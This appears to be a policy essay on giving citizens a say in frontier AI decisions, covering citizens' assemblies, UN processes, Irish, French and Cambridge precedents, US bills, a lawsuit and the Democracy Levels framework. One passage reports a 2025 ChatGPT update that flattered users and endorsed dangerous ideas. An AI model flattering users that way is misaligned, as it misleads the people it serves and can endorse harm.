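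The payoffs also depend on how likely leaders think the winner is to keep control of its AI, so two presidents who disagree about that probability could see the same race as different games. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if the winner keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, with the other payoffs unchanged. If the chance of keeping control is five in six, winning alone is worth 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is one in two, winning alone is worth 3, and the game is a stag hunt.

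Landemore and Tang's argument therefore holds if leaders take loss of control seriously. They point out that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. But Trump denies their claim that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, so someone would first have to create the situation that the stag hunt describes. Persuading governments that the danger is real would do more to create it than assuring them that their rivals are trustworthy.

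### What citizens could add to inspectors

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. They think verification has begun with the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk levels used in the evaluations, which won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

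Members of the global assembly, chosen by lottery, would rely on inspectors to tell them whether a company had secretly trained a larger model, so the assembly would add little as a credible witness. If the Chinese government trusted the inspectors, it wouldn't need the assembly to vouch for them, and if it didn't, a hundred lay people repeating their findings would be unlikely to change its mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for decades with international staff and no citizens' assembly.

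An assembly could be more useful in setting the limit that inspectors check. A limit written by Anthropic or the White House would look to the Chinese like a way of preserving an American lead, and Americans would be just as suspicious of one written in Beijing. People with no stake in either side could also decide how much safety is enough to lift the limit, which is partly a question of values.

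The speed limit could differ between kinds of AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of a Japanese television interview, Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems people understand even less than rockets should go to the safe areas instead. An assembly could set the boundary between the two groups, and specialists could then work out which systems fall on each side.

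Public participation could also make an international agreement politically harder to break. Opponents could easily attack a president who abandoned a limit that a public body had approved. Slowing AI development is already popular in America. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording differed. This pressure would be much weaker in China, where voters can't remove the leadership, so public participation would do less to reassure America that China would keep to the agreement.

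### What exists so far

The UN has the broadest membership of any possible convenor. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces how it became involved in AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact the next year. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help countries reach agreement.

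The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It gives every government a place to discuss AI, including the many that have no frontier companies, but it can't bind any of them. The General Assembly also restricted the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, which leaves out much of what the United States and China are competing over. The American government has been hostile to anything stronger. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

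Guterres is leaving after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for this work. Anyone hoping that the UN will convene a global assembly will have to persuade the new Secretary-General.

Ordinary citizens have no guaranteed seats in the Dialogue. Company leaders get a hearing at the UN more easily. Altman, for example, was due to brief the Security Council in the week that world leaders gathered in New York in September 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat.

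The campaign released a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, including practical steps for supporting a citizens' track. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies on AI. The track doesn't yet have an official place in the Dialogue.

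A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first subject was climate change. Patel and Wilson, who help to lead it, wrote in March 2025 that it planned to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026, more than a year after its launch.

### Drawing a lottery from eight billion people

No register lists everyone in the world, so organisers have to select places at random before they select people. The first Global Assembly, which discussed climate change online in 2021, had 100 members. Its organisers drew 100 points on a map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen, and asked local organisations to recruit candidates near each point. A final draw selected one person per place so that the group resembled the world in traits such as age, sex and education. This method gives local recruiters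 a lot of influence over who enters the draw.

A 100-member global assembly with seats allocated by population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Most countries would have nobody. This allocation is fair if everyone's life counts equally, but four people can't show what Americans think, and an American president could easily dismiss them. The larger national assemblies in Landemore's third tier would help. If the United States and China each held one on the same question, their results could be considered alongside those of the global assembly.

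Most people would still never be invited. In a discussion published by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang describes how organisers could connect regional assemblies to a global one while also letting people online set the agenda for the regional assemblies. Someone in Peru who doesn't win a seat could then at least put a question to those who do.

Language is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The Conference on the Future of Europe worked in 24 languages, and AI can now translate speech among many more, although it does worse in languages with little written text. Unnoticed misunderstandings are a greater risk. American officials now use "super intelligence" for ordinary chatbots, so a literal translation of a proposal to ban superintelligence could lead a Vietnamese member to think the assembly was banning ChatGPT. Organisers could have separate translators translate each key term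 back into the original language to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

Authoritarian states are harder to include. A Chinese member who criticised Beijing's AI policy might face punishment after going home. If the government vetted the Chinese members, Americans would distrust them, but if organisers recruited them secretly, they would be in danger and Beijing would reject the result. Secret ballots would protect members' votes but not what they say in small groups. Some deliberation takes place in China. In 2005 the township of Zeguo used a deliberative poll to choose which public works to build, such as roads or a sewage plant, and the local government followed the results. But discussing the purpose of AI might challenge the national leadership in a way that choosing public works doesn't.

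Who proposes an assembly also matters. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and keeps it out of the UN, so it would be wary of an assembly that a Taiwanese ambassador helped propose, whatever its merits. Another country with good relations with both sides would make a better public sponsor.

A worldwide process would cost little compared with what large technology companies spend. If 100 countries each spent $1 million on a national assembly, the total would be $100 million. The four American companies with the largest plans for data centres expected to spend that much every hour and a half in 2026. But depending on these companies for money would be risky. Landemore asks technology leaders to put real resources behind the process, but a company that pays in stages could stop if it dislikes where the discussion is going. The companies could instead pay the full amount in advance into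 a fund that someone else controls.

Time may be the hardest limit. Landemore expects the full process to take several years, and powerful AI could arrive first if Amodei's forecast is right. A global assembly on AI's purposes could still be useful after that, but it would come too late to decide against building the first such systems. Organisers could start by asking only whether anyone should build superintelligence, and leave the rest of the constitution for later.

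### The argument for staying local

Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, who both work on public participation, think that money for a global assembly would do more good elsewhere. Chwalisz isn't opposed to the method, as she founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025), they argue that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level, which leaves a global assembly without a decision-maker to influence.

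Verhulst and Chwalisz also think global processes produce vague results. The 2021 climate assembly's declaration includes seven general one-sentence statements, one of which is that everybody must affirm and enforce the Paris climate agreement. They find it hard to identify any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the members.

Local processes can draw on knowledge of a particular place, and participants can see what happens to their advice. An assembly could decide how hospitals in one region should use AI, or what a university's students may do with it. People in different countries may want different rules for these uses, and they don't need to agree.

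Patel and Wilson argue, by contrast, that a handful of companies and state-backed laboratories shape AI globally, and that national regulation mostly responds to harm after it happens. A city can keep AI out of its schools, but it can't decide whether a company in California builds a more capable model. Bloomington's attempt to ban superintelligence ran into this problem.

Each side is right about different decisions. Verhulst and Chwalisz mostly discuss how people use AI in a particular place, and their argument is convincing there, but it doesn't help someone in Bloomington or Nairobi who objects to superintelligence being built anywhere. Still, Patel and Wilson's conclusion doesn't follow. Although the companies have worldwide influence, their offices and most of their data centres are in countries whose governments can regulate them. The power to stop frontier AI development is mainly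 in Washington and Beijing rather than at a global level.

The localist principle that people should deliberate close to those who can act therefore supports national assemblies in the United States and China, as well as city-level deliberation. It also supports an assembly for the European Union, because EU regulators already have power over AI companies in a market of about 450 million people. Verhulst and Chwalisz themselves propose an EU assembly. Congress could commission an American assembly without waiting for the UN, and could invite people from other countries to give evidence about how American AI would affect them.

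Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that local work should feed into a model with several layers, and the Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded, supports the Citizens' Track. Landemore's third tier also begins with local and national assemblies. The remaining disagreement is about what to fund first. Local assemblies are the better investment for rules on using AI, but for the decision to build superintelligence, the first money should go to assemblies in the countries that could stop it, with a global assembly to represent the four fifths of humanity who live elsewhere.

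## Giving the result force, and judging whether it mattered

If an American citizens' assembly voted against building superintelligence, no company would have to stop. The vote would have force only if someone with power had promised to act on it or a law required them to. Uptake, meaning what those in power do with a public body's recommendations, has varied widely in past cases.

### Six degrees of force

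The usual arrangements run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | What those in power must do | Who would have to grant it for frontier AI | How they could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Nothing | The convenor | Ignore the result |
| Promised written reply | Answer | A chief executive, president or minister | Answer vaguely or break the promise |
| Legal duty to respond | Answer with reasons | Congress or another legislature | Give reasons and refuse |
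| Lay seats or a veto in a company | Let lay members vote on decisions, or block some | The company's controlling owners, or a legislature | Outvote the members or change the company's rules |
| Vote in parliament | Vote on the record | The leaders who decide what legislators vote on | Amend the proposal heavily or defeat it |
| Binding referendum | Obey the result | State law in about half of American states; nationally, a constitutional amendment | Slant the question or pass a later law |

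The order is only rough, since a veto inside OpenAI would leave Google free to continue, while a law could bind both.

A promise to reply to the public sometimes leads to action as well. In 2011 the Obama White House promised to answer any online petition that collected enough signatures within 30 days. One petition asked for a Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*, and got a joking refusal. Another asked for the right to unlock mobile phones for use on other networks, and in 2014 Congress passed a law allowing it. But Barry and colleagues conclude from Obama's presidency that digital engagement can become symbolic.

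A legal duty to respond is harder to ignore. When an American agency proposes a rule, it must answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations of the council's assemblies and justify any it rejects. Congress could give an assembly on AI the same right to a response.

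Those in power can also commit in advance to a specific action. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people be able to report harm from an AI system, and that the organisation collecting the reports decide beforehand what pattern would make it act. The paper describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week of complaints online. Nobody had promised users anything, and OpenAI noticed because the problem was widespread and easy to mock. A fixed trigger would also help people whose problems don't spread on social media. A government could make the same kind of promise about any conditions an assembly attaches to its recommendations.

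### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983 Ireland amended its constitution to give a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, which made nearly all abortions illegal. Politicians avoided the subject for years. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The founding resolution committed the government to respond in parliament to every recommendation, and to give a timetable for a referendum if it accepted a recommendation that needed one.

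The members spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it was, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, although they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's report. It accepted abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected the proposal to allow it for social and economic reasons up to 22 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the ban, and parliament legalised abortion that December.

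*Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, an article by Landemore and Rich Wilson published by Democracy Without Borders, credits the Irish assemblies with producing referendums and breakthrough laws. The order of events supports this, but the assembly wasn't the only cause. Campaigners had been pressing for change long before 2016, and about three quarters of voters told exit pollsters that they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. The assembly probably affected the timing and content of the law more than the winning margin. It showed cautious politicians that ordinary people who had studied the issue would go further than many of them had expected.

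Holding an assembly and a referendum doesn't guarantee change. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that followed from a later assembly on gender equality. The government had worded the care amendment more weakly than the assembly wanted, and 73.9% of voters rejected it.

Ireland can't change its constitution without a referendum, so everyone knew from the start that voters would have the final say on the ban. American AI policy has no such requirement, so Congress could pass or reject a law on superintelligence without asking voters.

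### How many of France's 149 proposals survived?

Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without a filter", to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The 150 members finished their work in June 2020 with 149 proposals. What happened to these depends on who was counting:

- **Macron** accepted 146 within days. He refused a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution.
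- **The government** claimed in 2021 that it had carried out more than 100, at least in part.
- **Reporterre**, an environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10% without weakening them.
- **The members** met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

The proposal on domestic flights explains most of the disagreement. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The law parliament passed in August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. Macron could count the proposal as accepted and the government as partly carried out, while Reporterre could reasonably count it as weakened.

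The counts also give every proposal equal weight, so a rule about advertising counts as much as compulsory insulation of millions of homes, though the insulation would cut emissions far more. It would be better to estimate how much of the target 40% cut in emissions would come from the measures that became law. The members gave the government an even lower mark, 2.5 out of 10, on whether its decisions would bring France close to that target.

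Macron's promise was the main mistake, because the French parliament can amend bills under the constitution, so a president can't guarantee that proposals will become law unfiltered. A president who commissioned an assembly on AI could make a more modest promise that is easier to check, such as sending the exact text to Congress and publishing a reason for every change the administration wants. Paris has since tried to connect citizens and legislators more closely. Its permanent assembly drafts measures with city councillors, and Barry and colleagues associate this with more durable policies.

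### The Cambridge board that could have said no

The closest precedent for lay people deciding whether risky research may proceed comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill, while others thought the danger was tiny. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for three months. The council later extended the pause.

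The city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether the recombinant DNA research would endanger public health. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, and none worked in the field. They spent about a hundred hours hearing scientists, questioning them and discussing the evidence, and they staged a mock trial in which the two sides argued their cases.

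In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with stricter precautions than the federal government required. It also wrote that decisions like this "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The council put the main recommendations into a city ordinance in February.

The federal rules covered only government-funded research, while the ordinance covered everyone in the city, including companies. Many biotechnology firms later set up in Cambridge, so the ordinance didn't drive the industry away. Clear local rules may have reassured them, although the nearby universities were surely a bigger attraction.

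The Cambridge council had two advantages that a city would lack in the case of superintelligence. The laboratories were within its boundaries, and its power to protect public health gave it a legal basis for acting. But national governments could copy the pause, which was the most useful feature of the Cambridge process. The board could seriously consider a refusal because the experiments were on hold while it met.

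### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered. This was the US government's largest recent request for public views on AI policy. The White House published 10,068 comments that April and released the plan in July, with more than 90 recommended actions.

Anyone could respond to the request for comments, but Trump's order had already set American dominance in AI as the aim. Officials asked for the most important policies to achieve this and for ways to avoid burdening companies. Commenters could object to the aim, but the officials had no instructions to reconsider it.

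The officials didn't publish a reply to the comments or link each action to a source, so the comments' influence is hard to trace. Companies had asked for faster permits for data centres, support for open models and relief from state laws, and the plan moved in their direction on all three. The comments may not have been the reason, since the administration already favoured much of this. Many artists and writers had objected to companies training models on their work without permission. The plan didn't address copyright, and at its launch Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from.

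This was a request for information, so the legal duty to answer comments on a proposed rule didn't apply. The White House could still have answered the 50 most common requests in a table, giving a decision and a reason for each. This would have taken a few officials perhaps a couple of weeks.

### Seats and vetoes inside the companies

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world, or adding one to the board. Landemore and Wilson repeat the idea in the Democracy Without Borders article. They argue that companies have a conflict between profit and human welfare, and that OpenAI set up a board with a duty to humanity for this reason. They quote the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as saying he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries".

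OpenAI's history shows how hard it is for a board to use its power. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, with a mostly new board. A citizens' assembly would have had a better claim to speak for the public than those directors, but the staff could still have left. An assembly would also be poorly suited to supervising a company month by month, since its members would have other jobs and little experience of reading accounts.

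A veto over a few named decisions would suit lay people better. OpenAI could be required to get an assembly's consent before training a system above an agreed level of capability, and the assembly would meet only when OpenAI wanted to do so. Similar vetoes exist in other industries. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters. The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI could agree to a citizens' veto, or legislators could require one.

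Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to give outsiders more power than a company's investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors, which gives them more influence than a few lay seats would. But Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023, trustees choose their successors, and most have been experts in policy, security or charity work. The public has no part in choosing the trustees, who represent its interests as they understand them.

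The trust could fill one or two places by lottery, or have an assembly approve new trustees. The founders would probably have to agree, because they control most of the votes on Anthropic's rules. Their control is also the weakness of the arrangement, because people who can grant the public a seat in a company can usually take it away unless a law protects it.

### What the bills in Congress offer

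Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Judging by the sponsors' summaries and Hashim and colleagues' comparison, none would give a citizens' assembly or any other group of lay people a part in the decisions.

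The FRONTIER Act would give the public the clearest opportunity to participate. Under the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, officials would consult the public before making three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Companies would also have to publish redacted reports of their yearly audits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

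But the July version left the hardest judgement to private auditors. The largest companies would each hire a licensed auditor to assess whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to "outweigh its catastrophic risk". The bill counted an incident as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Whether cheaper medicines outweigh some chance of 50 deaths is partly a question of values, so Congress could have an assembly set the acceptable level of risk and leave auditors to check whether companies meet it.

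The July version also barred states and cities from adding their own requirements on auditing, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. That would have blocked some ballot initiatives, which are the strongest tool voters have in many states. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Since 1954, nuclear law has allowed people whose interests a licence may affect to ask for a hearing. Schiff could involve the public by adding a similar right to his bill. Nearly everyone could claim that a frontier model affects them, though, so the regulator would need a way to group objections.

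The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the decision about how fast AI should advance. It would let CAISI, a government testing centre, limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. An assembly could use that time to advise on where to set the limits.

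The sponsors have asked for views on the bills, mainly from organisations. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published an early draft to get feedback from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan said in a statement on Capitol Releases that she had worked with the advocacy group Public Knowledge to address its criticisms. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, credited feedback for a much better second draft, with narrower limits on state laws (also on Capitol Releases). The sponsors acted on feedback quickly, but the feedback they used came from people who read bills professionally.

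Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, was seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a committee chair could then invite a randomly selected panel to examine the bills without waiting for any to pass.

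### Going to court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

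A court order would have more force than any consultation because a company that disobeyed it would face penalties. The plaintiffs can also ask for internal documents and sworn testimony, which an ordinary citizens' assembly can't demand. But winning will be difficult because private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe hasn't yet caused any such loss.

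Even if the nonprofits won, the public wouldn't have decided what AI is for. Nobody elected the nonprofits to represent the public, and in California's courts judges, not juries, decide claims under this law. A judge would consider whether the companies had broken the law, which is a narrower question than whether people want superintelligence. The case could still push Congress to act, since companies that fear a court-ordered ban may prefer a statute.

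### Five questions for judging an exercise

Anyone can check whether a participatory exercise mattered by asking five questions:

1. **Who set the question?** Find the original invitation or call for proposals, and see whether its author had a stake in the answer.
2. **Was "no" an available answer?** Look for what would have happened if participants had rejected the whole project.
3. **Who was missing?** Compare the participants with everyone the decision affects, including people in other countries.
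4. **Did each recommendation get a reply?** Look for a published list with a decision and a reason for each.
5. **What changed that would not have changed otherwise?** Compare the convenor's plans before the exercise with what it did afterwards.

The hardest question is whether the assembly mattered, because convenors like to count things they already intended to do. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts 12, or 60%. If the government had already planned nine of those 12, the assembly changed the outcome for at most three of the remaining 11 recommendations, or 27%. Even those three may have had other causes, so it helps to compare the government with similar ones that held no assembly.

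In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published 11 good practice principles for deliberative processes. They cover the purpose of a process, who takes part, what information participants receive and how much time they have, which should include at least four full days of meetings. Under the accountability principle, the convenor should publicly commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them, and report on progress. The principles are a good test of design, but a well-designed process can still have little effect. The French convention, for example, met for seven weekends with plenty of expert help, and its members were bitterly disappointed.

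### The Democracy Levels

The Democracy Levels framework measures how much power a convenor has handed over. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, modelled it partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** the authority, such as a company, decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a democratic process informs the authority, which interprets the results as it likes.
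- **Level 2:** the process produces a decision that is ready to use and takes effect by default. The authority can change or veto it only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding as long as it is feasible and within the remit.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically when a certain condition is met, for instance when a company is about to release a new model.
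- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's 2023 public constitution experiment was arguably at Level 1, because Anthropic chose what to do with the results. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting principles beforehand, and Level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding commitment to adopt them. Meta's forums are also at Level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of appointed experts, is at Level 4 for individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, where its decisions are binding, but only at Level 1 for general policy, where it gives advice. The board was never meant to represent the public, so a body can reach a high level without being democratic.

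They warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process only commits the authority to a bad decision. They therefore pair the levels with questions about the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust.

A level also applies only within a remit. A company could reach Level 3 by giving the public binding power over its chatbot's style of humour, without giving the public any say in whether to build superintelligence. A process at a low level can also have considerable influence. The Cambridge board was formally at Level 1, since the council could have ignored it, yet it had more influence over dangerous research than any AI company has given the public so far. The framework shows what a convenor has promised, and the five questions are needed to find out what resulted.

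### Participation for show

The harshest critics think company exercises are mainly for show. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme and interviewed or emailed representatives of six of its ten teams. They cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who argued that an exercise must be binding to be democratic, and that with nothing at stake it is merely "market research". Lovely also describes Anthropic's experiment as market research. Another charge is participation-washing, which means using narrow forms of participation to hold off real regulation.

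Moats and Ganguly don't doubt the teams' good intentions, and the teams told them that OpenAI hadn't tried to steer the work. But many of the teams had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

Harris's rule is too strict. The Irish assembly and the Cambridge board both influenced laws, though neither could bind anyone. But in both cases elected politicians had to deal with the result in public. A company that consults people about its own product faces much less such pressure, so it is reasonable to suspect that the consultation is market research until the company can point to a decision it made because of the consultation and would have preferred not to make.

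Companies may also miss what people care about by deciding the subject in advance. Moats and Ganguly held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, expecting them to complain that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western. The teachers didn't mind that, but one worried that if schools across India used similar AI-written quizzes, students would learn to predict the questions. If asked an open question, participants may even conclude that they don't need AI at all, an answer that OpenAI wasn't looking for in its programme.

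### Scoring two exercises

The five questions can be turned into a rough score, with 2 points for a good answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for a bad one. Here are the results for the Cambridge board and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme:

1. **Who set the question?** In Cambridge, elected councillors started the process and a city manager answerable to them wrote the remit. They limited it to public health, but they had no stake in the research (2). OpenAI wrote its own call for proposals, which required at least 500 participants and sketched a voting system much like Polis. Most of the teams then imitated it (0).
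2. **Was "no" available?** The Cambridge board could have recommended a ban, and the city had paused the experiments in the meantime (2). OpenAI's participants could suggest how a model should behave but had no way to reject it (0).
3. **Who was missing?** The Cambridge members were appointed, not drawn by lottery, and nobody represented neighbouring towns that an escaped microbe could have reached (1). Most of OpenAI's teams recruited representative samples, and one worked with disabled people and people from poorer countries. But OpenAI acknowledged that people anxious about AI may have been less willing to take part (1).
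4. **Did each recommendation get a reply?** The Cambridge council turned the board's main recommendations into law within about a month (2). OpenAI published the teams' reports and some general lessons, but participants got no decision on each of their proposals (0).
5. **What changed?** Without the board, Harvard would probably have started sooner under the federal rules alone, and private laboratories would have had no binding rules (2). OpenAI continued working with some of the researchers and later ran its own consultation on the Model Spec, so the programme had some influence on its methods (1).

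Cambridge gets 9 points out of 10 and OpenAI gets 2. Another scorer might change either total by a point or two, but Cambridge would still score higher.

OpenAI could fairly object that its programme was a research pilot, which it had openly described as non-binding. The programme did well as research, because ten teams tried out new methods that other organisations can use. The low score means only that the company shouldn't cite the programme as evidence that the public has had a say in its decisions.

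The total can also hide the most important failure. An exercise on superintelligence could score 8 points for a neutral convenor, a perfect sample, a reply to every recommendation and several new safety rules, but 0 on the second question because participants had no chance to refuse.
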